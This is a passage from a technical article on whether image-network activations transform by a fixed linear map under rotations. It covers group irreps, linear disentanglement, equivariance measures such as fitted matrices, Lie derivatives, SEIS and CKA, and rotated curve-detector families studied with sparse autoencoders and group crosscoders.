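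With λ = 1, the feature is invariant and carries no information about orientation. With λ = −1, it changes sign at every quarter-turn, so it has one sign at 0° and 180° and the other at 90° and 270°. Such a feature can distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones, but not an upright dog from an upside-down one. Since the strengths in the hypothesis are never negative, the sign change appears in the direction: ρ(r)D = −D.

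Adding an offset doesn't help. Suppose a quarter-turn sends the point h to λh + t. If λ = 1, four turns add 4t, so t must be zero. With λ = −1, the points flip around t/2 and still take only two positions. If the group contains rotations by every angle, the sign change is impossible too, because λ would have to get from 1 to −1 as the angle grew smoothly, without taking any value in between.

A feature that records all four orientations and obeys the extended hypothesis needs either a plane or a family of directions. A network could instead put the orientations at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, but a quarter-turn would then move 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 0. This map isn't linear, so the extended hypothesis rules it out.

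### Splitting a space into irreducible parts

To see all the possibilities, we need to break larger spaces into the smallest pieces that the group does not mix. An invariant subspace is one that every ρ(g) maps to itself, though ρ(g) may move the vectors within it. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is a matrix representation whose only invariant subspaces are the zero subspace and the whole space.

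For a finite group, every matrix representation splits completely into irreps. In suitable coordinates, each ρ(g) has small blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the blocks are in the same places for every g. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* compares this decomposition to Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into frequencies.

With real numbers, C4 has three irreps:

- a line on which r does nothing
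- a line on which r multiplies by −1
- a plane that r turns by 90°

A quarter-turn moves every line in the plane, so the plane can't be split further. Textbooks often list four one-dimensional irreps for C4 instead, in which r multiplies by 1, i, −1 or −i, because they use complex numbers. Multiplying by i is a quarter-turn of the complex plane. Network activations are real, so the irreps for i and −i combine to form the plane.

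A linear action of C4 divides a layer's activation space into copies of these three pieces, whatever the layer's size. A fully invariant layer has only fixed lines. A layer with 256 activations could have 100 fixed lines, 56 lines that change sign and 50 planes.

### Four directions and a circle

A network might represent orientation with a family of directions, using D_0 for the upright dog, D_1 after one quarter-turn, D_2 after two and D_3 after three. Assume for now that the four are linearly independent. We can write any combination c_0 D_0 + c_1 D_1 + c_2 D_2 + c_3 D_3 as (c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3). A quarter-turn moves each direction to the next and the last to the first, so it changes (c_0, c_1, c_2, c_3) to (c_3, c_0, c_1, c_2). This cyclic shift is called the regular representation, and *EquiVLA* (2026), which applies equivariance to robot control, uses it together with the irreps above.

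This four-dimensional space splits as follows:

- (1, 1, 1, 1) stays the same under the shift.
- (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1), so it changes sign.
- (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, −1), which in turn becomes (−1, 0, 1, 0). These vectors span a plane, and the shift turns it by 90°.

All three irreps of C4 appear, once each. Every direction in the family has a part in each of them. For example, D_0 = (1, 0, 0, 0) is ¼(1, 1, 1, 1) + ¼(1, −1, 1, −1) + ½(1, 0, −1, 0). The full list is:

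| Direction | Multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) | Multiple of (1, −1, 1, −1) | Position in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_0 | ¼ | ¼ | (½, 0) |
| D_1 | ¼ | −¼ | (0, ½) |
| D_2 | ¼ | ¼ | (−½, 0) |
| D_3 | ¼ | −¼ | (0, −½) |

The last column gives four points on a circle, 90° apart. From the same activations, we can say either that the network stores orientation as an angle in the plane or that it has a separate detector for each orientation, along one of the four directions.

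The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when a network has only the plane. It then needs two dimensions instead of four, but it can't represent opposite orientations together. For example, D_0 + D_2, which could stand for one upright dog and one upside-down dog, is (1, 0, 1, 0). Its position in the plane is (0, 0), the same as for no dog. With all four dimensions, the coefficients of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are both ½ rather than 0, so the network can distinguish the two dogs from no dog.

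Real networks can lie anywhere between these extremes, because the four directions need not be orthogonal or even independent. Suppose ρ(r) preserves angles and each direction has length 1, with 90% of its squared length in a fixed line and 10% in a plane. Then neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.9 and opposite ones have a cosine of 0.8. All four are nearly the same, as we would expect in a network that is almost invariant, but the small differences between them still form a circle. A change of coordinates can stretch that circle into an ellipse, which is consistent with what Yao and colleagues warn about angles. The division into lines and planes remains, because an invertible matrix maps invariant subspaces to invariant subspaces.

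Larger groups split a family of directions into more pieces. Under rotations by 45°, a family of eight directions splits into a fixed line, a line that changes sign, and three planes. Rotating the image by 45° turns the three planes by 45°, 90° and 135°. Under D4, which combines 90° rotations with mirror flips, a family of eight splits into four lines and two planes. Each transformation in D4 still either fixes a given line or reverses its sign, so adding flips gives a single line no new way to record orientation.

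### Images that look the same after a turn

A plain centred rectangle looks the same after a half-turn, so ρ(r²) must leave its activation unchanged. The half-turn fixes every vector on both kinds of line and reverses every vector in the plane. The rectangle's activation therefore has no component in the plane, and its two orientations can differ only along the lines where a quarter-turn changes the sign. A change of sign can distinguish two orientations, and the rectangle has only two. By the orbit–stabiliser theorem, the size of its orbit is the number of group elements divided by the number that leave the image unchanged, which is 4/2 = 2.

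The restriction applies to the whole activation, not to each feature in it. For example, a rectangle's left and right edges could have separate directions that the half-turn swaps, provided both are equally strong. An image can also contain symmetric objects without being symmetric itself. Erdogan and Lucic built test images with one shape in each quadrant. Two of their eight shapes, a rectangle and a diagonal, have only two orientations, but turning the image still moves them to other quadrants.

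Symmetric images cause trouble for any method that has to report an image's orientation. Suppose c(x) is the group element that takes the canonical input to x. Turning the image should turn the answer, so we want c(gx) = g c(x). If a half-turn r² leaves x unchanged, then c(x) = c(r²x) = r² c(x), which would make r² the identity. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) uses this contradiction to show that no such rule can exist for inputs with symmetries of their own. This does not contradict the extended hypothesis, because the two possible answers, 0° and 180°, lead to the same activation. But anyone training a network to output a single answer has to account for this ambiguity. Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) designed a method that does so in *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, and found that it learned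 better encodings of images with rotational symmetries.

### Choosing the canonical input

No member of an orbit is mathematically special, even when images have a natural upright version, as photographs of dogs do. *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* (2022) describes a network that learns its own canonical version of each input. This version is arbitrary, and a different architecture or random starting point leads to a different one.

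Turning every canonical input by the same element h only changes each direction D_i in the dictionary to ρ(h)D_i and leaves the strengths the same. But if the canonical version is upright for one photograph of a dog and sideways for another, the dictionary needs both D_7 and ρ(r)D_7 for the snout, which undoes part of the reduction in its size. The extended hypothesis therefore needs a way of choosing canonical versions that treats similar images alike, but it doesn't provide one.

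Erdogan and Lucic tested how much the choice of canonical members matters in a toy model with 16-dimensional inputs built from 8 to 32 known features. They chose the members at random and repeated the experiment five times. The directions their method found had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.88 with the true ones, depending on the number of features and the training objective. The similarity was slightly lower and more variable than with a fixed choice, which they attribute to features from differently chosen orbits being less orthogonal to one another. The toy model satisfies the hypothesis by construction, so the result shows only that the method can still work with a poor choice when the rest of the hypothesis holds.

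### Objects that turn separately

The matrix ρ(g) describes a turn of the whole image. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, each animal can independently have any of four orientations, giving 16 arrangements. The rotations in C4 turn both animals together, so only four arrangements are reachable from any starting point, and the 16 form four orbits.

The hypothesis still applies to each orbit, but it loses much of its reduction in the number of directions. If we choose the versions with an upright dog as canonical, the cat appears in all four orientations among them, and every cat feature needs four directions again. *Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies* (2026) encounters the same problem with robots that handle several objects. When objects rotate independently, no single group element produces the change, so a rule about rotating the whole scene gives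 no prediction for it.

One repair, which works only if the objects' contributions add, is to give each object its own group element, so that the activation is ρ(g_1) Σ z_i D_i for the dog plus ρ(g_2) Σ z_j D_j for the cat. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) shows how interactions between objects can break this separation. In its simulated scenes, moving or turning one object alone preserves the laws of motion as long as the objects don't interact. Once they exert torques on one another, only movements of the whole scene preserve those laws. Something similar should hold for a dog with a ball in its mouth, since turning the ball alone changes how the two fit together, and a network may well have features for that fit.

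### Linear symmetry-based disentanglement

Higgins and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had already put linear group actions at the centre of a definition, though for a different purpose. Researchers had long wanted networks to learn "disentangled" encodings, which keep the separate factors behind an image apart, but they disagreed about what that meant. The definition starts from a group that is a product of smaller groups, G = G_1 × … × G_n, such as horizontal movement, vertical movement and change of colour. An encoding is disentangled if:

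1. The group acts on the encoding space.
2. The encoding is equivariant.
3. The space splits into parts Z_1, …, Z_n, and each G_i affects only Z_i.

If the action is also linear, the encoding is a linear disentangled representation. Later papers call this linear symmetry-based disentanglement, or LSBD.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate it with a small world in which one object moves on an N × N grid and takes one of N colours. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the colours also form a loop. Horizontal position, vertical position and colour are each represented as an angle on a circle in a separate plane. A horizontal position of x steps has the angle 360° × x/N, and moving one step horizontally rotates that plane by 360°/N and leaves the other two unchanged. With N = 4, each plane is the same as the one in the C4 example.

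The definition also shows that some factors can't be separated. The group of rotations of a solid object isn't a product of the rotations about three axes, because turning the object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order. All rotations in space must therefore share one part of the encoding. Colour can still have its own part, because changing the colour and turning the object don't affect each other.

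Neither C4 nor D4, the groups in Erdogan and Lucic's experiments, is a product of smaller groups, so LSBD has only one factor and requires only that ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x) for some matrix representation ρ of the group. This is half of the extended hypothesis, and LSBD has no counterpart to the other half, the sparse sum. LSBD separates transformations from one another, whereas the extended hypothesis separates an image's features from one another and from the transformation. LSBD also requires the parts Z_i to be fully independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions, but superposition allows far more features than dimensions.

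LSBD handles the dog and the cat better. The group is then C4 × C4, and LSBD requires one part of the space to respond only to the dog's orientation and another only to the cat's. Suppose a network instead had an independent direction for each of the 16 arrangements, with each animal's orientations numbered from 0 to 3. We can add these directions, weighting each by +1 if the arrangement's two numbers have an even sum and −1 if they have an odd sum. The result changes sign when either animal makes a quarter-turn, so it belongs to neither part, and the encoding is entangled.

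Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce LSBD reliably. Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder called CCI-VAE, one of the best disentangling methods of the time, on their grid world. It separated position and colour but arranged each along a straight line, on which moving one step adds a constant. Adding a constant isn't a linear action, and the encoding didn't capture that the edges of the grid join up. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) found that standard variational autoencoders don't learn linear disentangled encodings even for simple problems, unless the training loss favours them.

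This is a weak reason for caution about the extended hypothesis. Such variational autoencoders compress an image into a few numbers, and a single number can't represent a cyclic position linearly. Layers with hundreds of numbers have room for the planes and families that a linear action requires. Erdogan and Lucic also trained their autoencoders for the shape images on randomly rotated copies, so the training data covered every orientation, although nothing in the loss encouraged a linear action.

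## Measuring whether activations transform linearly

The extended hypothesis claims that one matrix ρ(g) works for every image. An obvious test is to fit a matrix to recorded activations and see how well it predicts new ones. Lenc and Vedaldi did this more than a decade ago. For each image transformation g, they looked for a matrix A and an offset b such that

ψ(gx) ≈ Aψ(x) + b

The offset makes the map affine, which is slightly more general than the hypothesis allows.

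### A million coefficients and 1,000 images

Lenc and Vedaldi began with HOG, the hand-designed encoding that counts edges in each cell of an image. They predicted a 5 × 5 block of cells in the transformed image from a 9 × 9 block in the original, because a rotation can bring in edges from outside the smaller block. Even this small problem has about a million coefficients, roughly 2,500 for each predicted number.

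The training set had 1,000 images. With more unknowns than examples, ordinary least squares can fit the training images perfectly in many ways, and it did badly on new images. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, did better. The best method allowed only five non-zero coefficients for each predicted number, or 0.2% of the total.

Sparsity helped because the true map is close to a reordering of the entries, so each new entry depends on very few old ones. For a half-turn, the map is exactly a reordering of HOG's entries, and the sparse method recovered it with no error, while least squares and ridge regression did not. A poor fit can therefore come from the fitting method even when an exact matrix exists.

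Lenc and Vedaldi also tested whether a classifier could use the predicted encodings. They trained one to tell cat faces from dog faces, then rotated the test images. Its accuracy fell quickly, but applying the fitted map to the encodings restored it almost to its original level at every angle.

### A transformation layer for convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each layer's activation is a grid with a list of numbers, called channels, at every position. Rotating the image should move each list to a new position and mix the channels. For example, after a quarter-turn, a channel for vertical edges should have the values that a channel for horizontal edges had before, moved to their new positions. The mixing should be the same everywhere because the network applies the same filters at every position.

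Lenc and Vedaldi combined these two steps in a "transformation layer", which moves the positions by a fixed rule and then mixes the channels with a small set of learned filters. This layer needs far fewer coefficients than a full matrix. They inserted it at different depths of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and trained only the new filters to make the rest of the network classify transformed images correctly. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 43% of untransformed images.

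| Position of the transformation layer | Error on vertically flipped images | Error after a quarter-turn | Channels nearly invariant to a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation layer | 75% | 75% | – |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 11% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 31% |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 48% | 49% | 26% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 51% | 53% | 22% |

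A linear map at the first layer removed almost all the extra error caused by rotating images 90°, while one at the fifth layer removed about two thirds of it. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised, so perfect maps may not exist there for transformations missing from the training data. By contrast, the error on images flipped left to right was only 44% without any map, and 99.6% of the channels in the fifth layer were nearly invariant to the flip.

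These error rates don't directly measure how closely the mapped activations match the true ones. From the third layer onwards, filters trained on classification gave fewer classification errors than sparse regression, but sparse regression reproduced the activations more accurately. The later layers evidently use only part of the information in an activation. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026), which studies such maps for image editing, argues that the most reliable check is to turn the mapped features back into images.

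### The fitted matrix and the baseline

Erdogan and Lucic fitted matrices to the networks on which they later trained SAEs. For C4 they learned a single matrix M and required M, M² and M³ to predict the activations after rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°. This is stricter than fitting each angle separately, because it also tests whether the matrices combine as the rotations do. For D4 they added a second matrix for the flip.

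They measured the fit by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance of the activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average activation every time scores 0. They also reported a baseline in which M is the identity matrix, which predicts that the rotated image has the same activation as the original. The last column below gives the share of the baseline's error that the fitted matrix removes, (R² − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

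| Network, under C4 | R² of fitted matrix | R² of unchanged activation | Share of remaining variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, images of shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Fully connected network (MLP), images of shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT), images of shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy model | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

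Erdogan and Lucic conclude that the learned matrix explains over 97% of the variance that rotations cause in all three networks tested on shapes. That is fair for the convolutional network and the MLP, but not for the vision transformer. Its R² of 0.981 counts all the variance in the activations, including differences between images, and predicting no change already scores 0.950. The matrix explains 62% of the remaining variance. Under D4, that share is 97%, 91%, 68%, 38% and 42% for the five networks.

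If rotations preserve lengths in activation space, they move only a small part of the vision transformer's activation. A vector u in a plane that a quarter-turn rotates by 90° changes by 0, √2‖u‖, 2‖u‖ and √2‖u‖ under the four rotations. Its average squared change is 2‖u‖², and the same is true of a vector u on a line where the quarter-turn reverses the sign. A baseline of 0.950 therefore means that only about 2.5% of the variance lies in parts that rotations move, or slightly less if the average leaves out the rotation by 0°. Even a matrix whose predictions for this part were completely wrong could have a high R².

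The share in the last column is very sensitive to small errors when the baseline is close to 1. Erdogan and Lucic give an uncertainty of about 0.003 for the vision transformer's R², which alone moves its share between roughly 56% and 68%.

The two networks with near-perfect fits are small autoencoders that Erdogan and Lucic trained themselves, on randomly rotated images of simple shapes. The other three are larger networks that other researchers had trained on photographs, galaxies and blood cells. The evidence for a linear map is weakest in these larger networks, which are the ones people use. The fits don't show why. A larger network might transform its activations non-linearly, or it might have discarded information that the prediction needs. For the galaxy model, the method might also be the cause. Erdogan and Lucic treated the 256 channels at each pixel as a separate activation, so their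 matrix could not combine neighbouring pixels as Lenc and Vedaldi's filters could.

### Splitting an activation by symmetry type

We can measure, without fitting anything, how much of an activation changes under rotation. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) does this for networks that predict the forces between atoms, by splitting their internal features into components that correspond to the group's irreps.

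For C4, the method amounts to recording one entry of the activation for all four rotations of an image. Suppose the values are 4, 1, 2 and 1. They are the sum of three patterns:

- (2, 2, 2, 2), which is invariant
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which changes sign at every quarter-turn
- (1, 0, −1, 0), which belongs to the plane

The squared lengths are 16, 4 and 2, so 73% of the total is invariant, 18% changes sign and 9% lies in the plane.

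This gives more detail than one baseline score, but it can't test the extended hypothesis, because any four numbers can be split this way, whether or not a single matrix predicts them for every image.

### Lie derivatives

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how a network responds to very small transformations. Rotate the image by a small angle t, apply the network f, and then undo the rotation on the output. If f is equivariant, the result does not depend on t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes at t = 0:

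Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ_out(t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(t)x)] at t = 0

Here ρ_in(t) rotates the image and ρ_out(t) is the matching change in the output. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs.

The researcher has to choose ρ_out, the way the output is assumed to transform, in advance. Suppose an image has two properties p and q that turn with it, so that rotating the image by t changes p to p cos t − q sin t and q to p sin t + q cos t. If we assume that the output is invariant, so that ρ_out is the identity, then f = p² + q² correctly has a Lie derivative of zero. But f = (p, q) has the derivative (−q, p), although it is exactly equivariant, because the identity is the wrong ρ_out for it.

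Invariance is the right choice for a classifier's final output, and LEE has an advantage there over most other measures because it obeys a chain rule. The error of a whole network is therefore the sum of each layer's error after the later layers have amplified or reduced it. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error in convolutional networks to downsampling and to non-linear functions such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the initial step that cuts the image into patches.

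They attribute most of this error to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the detail in an image. With 8 samples across an image, a wave with 6 cycles produces the same samples as a wave with 2 cycles. If the true wave moves slightly to the right, the apparent one moves three times as far to the left, so no fixed rule for shifting the samples is correct for both waves. Quarter-turns of a square grid need no interpolation and so don't expose this problem, which is one reason tests with C4 are easier to interpret.

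Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 image classifiers. More accurate models were more equivariant, and convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers of the same accuracy, even though convolution is supposed to provide equivariance to shifts. Training mattered more than the choice between these two architectures. In one case, a better training recipe reduced equivariance error about as much as adding anti-aliasing filters, though the recipe's main forms of data augmentation blend or splice images and have no obvious link to symmetry. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in their training data.

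Having to choose ρ_out is a serious problem for hidden layers, because ρ_out is the unknown in the extended hypothesis. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) compared four networks for point clouds, one of which was exactly equivariant by construction. That network had the worst LEE score, 1.00, while an untrained network whose output barely depended on its input had the best, 0.25. LEE also can't test C4 equivariance directly, because C4 contains no small rotations.

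### Comparing positions before and after

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes a measure that does not need ρ_out. The method arranges a layer's activations in a table with one row per grid position and one column per combination of image and channel. A second table holds the activations for the transformed images. After the method discards the directions with the least variance, canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of the rows in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the rows in the other.

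The average correlation is the equivariance score. The invariance score is high only if the weights in the two tables are also similar. When Lin and colleagues directly shifted, scaled or rotated the feature maps of one layer, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. Random data scored near zero on both.

Lin and colleagues used small transformations, with rotations of at most 15°. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The fall in equivariance agrees with what Lenc and Vedaldi found for quarter-turns in AlexNet, but the rise in invariance does not, since the share of channels nearly invariant to a quarter-turn was smaller in AlexNet's fifth layer than in its first. In a vision transformer, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the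 middle layers and then fell to 0.47, while invariance never exceeded about 0.06.

Augmenting the training data with transformed images raised both the equivariance and invariance scores. In the deepest layer of ResNet-18, equivariance rose from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. Augmentation seems to make the network's response to a transformation more regular in general, rather than increasing invariance at the expense of equivariance.

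SEIS scores are hard to compare with R² because they count every pair of weighted sums equally, however little variance it has, whereas R² is dominated by the directions with the most variance. SEIS also accounts only for positions. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to a network that is exactly equivariant because it moves the positions and mixes the channels. The score was high when only the positions moved, but it indicated lost information when the channels were mixed as well. The learned filters in Lenc and Vedaldi's transformation layer are there to mix channels, so an ordinary network could easily have a good linear map and still get a low SEIS score.

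### Does each activation determine the other?

If ψ is equivariant, ψ(x) and ψ(gx) must determine each other, because ρ(g) is invertible. Schlesinger and colleagues test this with a method they call MIME. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, scaled so that a score of 1 means each determines the other completely. A lower score rules out equivariance for any ρ, linear or not.

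To compute the score exactly, they ran all 65,536 black-and-white 4 × 4 images through two simple filters and reduced the outputs to a small set of values. One filter measures brightness differences from left to right. It scored 1 for the half-turn, which only reverses the sign of its output, and 0.195 for the quarter-turn. This is the earlier case of an encoder that keeps only the right-minus-left difference p. The other filter, which treats horizontal and vertical differences alike, scored 1 for every rotation.

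MIME stops working when outputs are detailed enough to be unique. If every image has its own output, each output determines the one it is paired with, even when the pairs are randomly shuffled. With the original 16-pixel images and no filter, shuffled pairs scored the full 16 bits. Real activations are lists of continuous numbers and are nearly always unique.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), in a test called CKALE. They compute the activations for a set of images, subtract the average activation, and make a table of the dot products between every pair. They then make a second table in the same way for the rotated images. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. If ρ(g) is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, the tables are identical and CKA is 1.

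A linear map that stretches some directions can lower the CKA score. In the previous section's example, ρ(r) has the rows (0, −2) and (1/2, 0). If the activations of the upright images are spread equally in all directions, this map gives a CKA of about 0.75, although it is exactly linear. Schlesinger and colleagues correctly reply that every matrix representation of a finite group is orthogonal in suitable coordinates, but a trained network need not use those coordinates. They only assume that networks trained with augmentation come close to doing so.

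CKALE ranked the networks correctly on the point clouds. The distance from a perfect score, 1 − CKA, was zero for the exactly equivariant network, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained with augmentation, 0.042 for one trained without it, and 0.46 for an untrained one. Augmentation usually raised the score in the last layer across six kinds of task, including image recognition and predicting fluid flow. Adding colour to black-and-white images was an exception, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

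High CKA scores can also be misleading. When Schlesinger and colleagues coarsened a feature map by dropping samples, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed above 0.999. The resulting aliasing changes every activation a little but hardly affects how similar different images' activations are to one another.

### Squared outputs

In the same study, Schlesinger and colleagues constructed activations that are exactly equivariant but have no matrix ρ(g). They took a vector v that a rotation changes linearly, then made some outputs weighted sums of v's entries and the others squares of such sums.

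The four-pixel image gives a small version. A quarter-turn changes (p, q) to (−q, p). Let the activation be

(p, q, (p + 2q)²)

After the turn, the activation is (−q, p, (2p − q)²). The original activation determines p and q, so it also determines the new activation, and equivariance is exact.

But no matrix produces the new third entry. Such a matrix would need numbers a, b and c with

ap + bq + c(p + 2q)² = (2p − q)²

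for every image. Setting (p, q) to (1, 0) and then to (−1, 0) gives a + c = 4 and −a + c = 4, so c must be 4. Setting it to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1) gives b + 4c = 1 and −b + 4c = 1, so c must be 1/4. An offset doesn't help either, because the equation already holds at (0, 0), where both sides are zero.

A fitted affine map can have a very low R² here even though the activation is exactly equivariant. Suppose p and q vary independently across images, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Then p + 2q and 2p − q are independent, so the old third entry is independent of the new one. The best affine map predicts p and q perfectly but explains none of the variance in the third entry. That entry accounts for 50 of the total variance of 52, so R² is about 0.04.

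In Schlesinger and colleagues' own version, fitted maps left residuals of around 0.7, compared with about 1 for an affine fit to randomly shuffled pairs. Only mutual information gave a perfect score, and LEE did no better than chance. CKA fell to 0.74, still far above the 0.007 for the filter that isn't equivariant.

The quarter-turn acts linearly again if the activation includes all the pairwise products. It swaps p² and q² and changes pq to −pq, so it acts on the list (p, q, p², pq, q²) as a matrix that reorders entries and changes some signs. It does not act linearly on (p, q, (p + 2q)²) because it changes (p + 2q)² to (2p − q)² = 4p² − 4pq + q², which is a weighted sum of the three products but not of p, q and (p + 2q)².

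The same argument works for any vector v that changes to Pv. Each new entry is a weighted sum of old entries, so the product of two new entries is a weighted sum of products of old ones. But the number of products grows quickly with the length of v. A vector with 256 entries has 32,896 products, counting squares.

A network would often need far fewer. In the small example, adding (2p − q)² to the activation is enough, because a quarter-turn changes (p + 2q)² to (2p − q)² and (2p − q)² back to (p + 2q)². A layer with squared outputs can therefore satisfy the extended hypothesis if it has a matching output for every rotation.

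Schlesinger and colleagues count the large residuals as a failure of the fitted maps, since the activations are equivariant. For the extended hypothesis, which claims that a matrix exists, a large residual is the correct result. But it doesn't show whether the network has lost information or kept it in non-linear form. Either could account for the 38% of remaining variance that the matrix fails to explain in the vision transformer, the 63% in the galaxy model and the 52% in the blood-cell model. A high CKA score for the same activations would make lost information less likely but couldn't rule it out, because CKA is insensitive to aliasing.

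## Families of rotated features and group crosscoders

A fitted matrix gives one score for a whole layer, but it doesn't identify the features that change when an image is rotated. Researchers had already found some of these features by examining individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so shifting an image roughly shifts the network's activations, but nothing in its design creates a similar correspondence for rotation.

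### Neurons that detect one shape at different angles

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes ten neurons in the layer mixed3b that each detect curves at a different orientation. As a curve in the image rotates, one neuron's activity fades and the neuron for the next orientation becomes more active. If the ten orientations were evenly spaced, a turn of 36° would change the activations (c_1, c_2, …, c_10) to (c_10, c_1, …, c_9). A matrix can reorder entries in this way, so such a family would satisfy the extended hypothesis. The real family satisfies it only approximately. The paper notes that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing, and that some copies have slightly different connections from the rest.

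*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious family of 15 neurons in the layer before mixed3b. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smoother patterns on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. When tested on artificial images of this pattern at many angles, each neuron responded to a limited range, and together the 15 covered the full 360°. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar families, all roughly 30% of the way through the network.

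All 15 neurons take their input mainly from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. In each detector, the weights from the fine group are positive on one side and negative on the other, and the weights from the coarse group are the reverse. The detectors are rotated copies of one another because this arrangement of weights rotates from one to the next. Later neurons can combine the copies to remove the dependence on angle. For example, InceptionV1 builds circle detectors from curve detectors at all orientations.

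Families differ in how far an image must turn before the same neuron responds again. The image must make a full turn for curve detectors, a half-turn for line detectors, and a quarter-turn for detectors of hatched textures. Some neurons respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so turning the image by 180° has the same effect on them as swapping the two hues. These neurons therefore respond to both hue and rotation, which linear symmetry-based disentanglement would assign to separate subspaces.

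In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as one neuron for a person to the left of an animal and another for a person to the right. This fits Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that linear maps for quarter-turns work less well in AlexNet's deeper layers.

### Other evidence for rotated families

Researchers identified these families largely by eye, so they could have seen more order than there is. To check, Olah and colleagues trained a network designed so that half of its neurons had 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, although the network classified images very badly and they again compared the features by eye.

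Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, looked at many more networks but in less detail. They averaged all the kernels in each layer (the small grids of weights that a convolution slides over its input) and compared the average with its quarter-turns and flips. The averages were usually close to symmetric in networks trained to classify objects and scenes, but not in an untrained network. Training the same architecture to count heads produced much less symmetry. The result doesn't establish that families of rotated features exist, because kernels that are each symmetric would give a symmetric average, just as an even mix of rotated kernels would.

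*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect symmetry inside a network whose output respects it. The paper proves that if a network is equivariant from input to output, its parameters can be chosen so that every layer is equivariant and the network still computes the same function. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, meaning roughly that the function determines them up to a few harmless changes. InceptionV1 is not exactly equivariant to rotation, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain its curve detectors.

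### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve neurons leave some orientations poorly covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the part of mixed3b that contains most of these neurons, then tested its latents on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron detected.

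Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The latent for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger, as expected if the suspicion was right. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples rather than systematic measurements.

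The number of curve detectors may depend on the SAE as well as the network. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents spread their directions around the circle, and the larger ones had a slightly lower loss. The latents in the gaps between curve neurons might likewise divide a continuous range of orientations more finely. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if some curves were clearer than others, extra latents stopped helping after about four. Michaud and colleagues also found that many latents in an SAE trained on mixed3b had a near-duplicate. They could not tell whether these latents divided up a continuous feature or were copies.

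### How a group crosscoder works

An ordinary SAE represents a curve at 0° and a curve at 90° as unrelated latents. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) proposed adapting the crosscoder to find the relation automatically. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to find features shared by several layers or models. Gorton replaced the different layers with rotated and flipped versions of one image.

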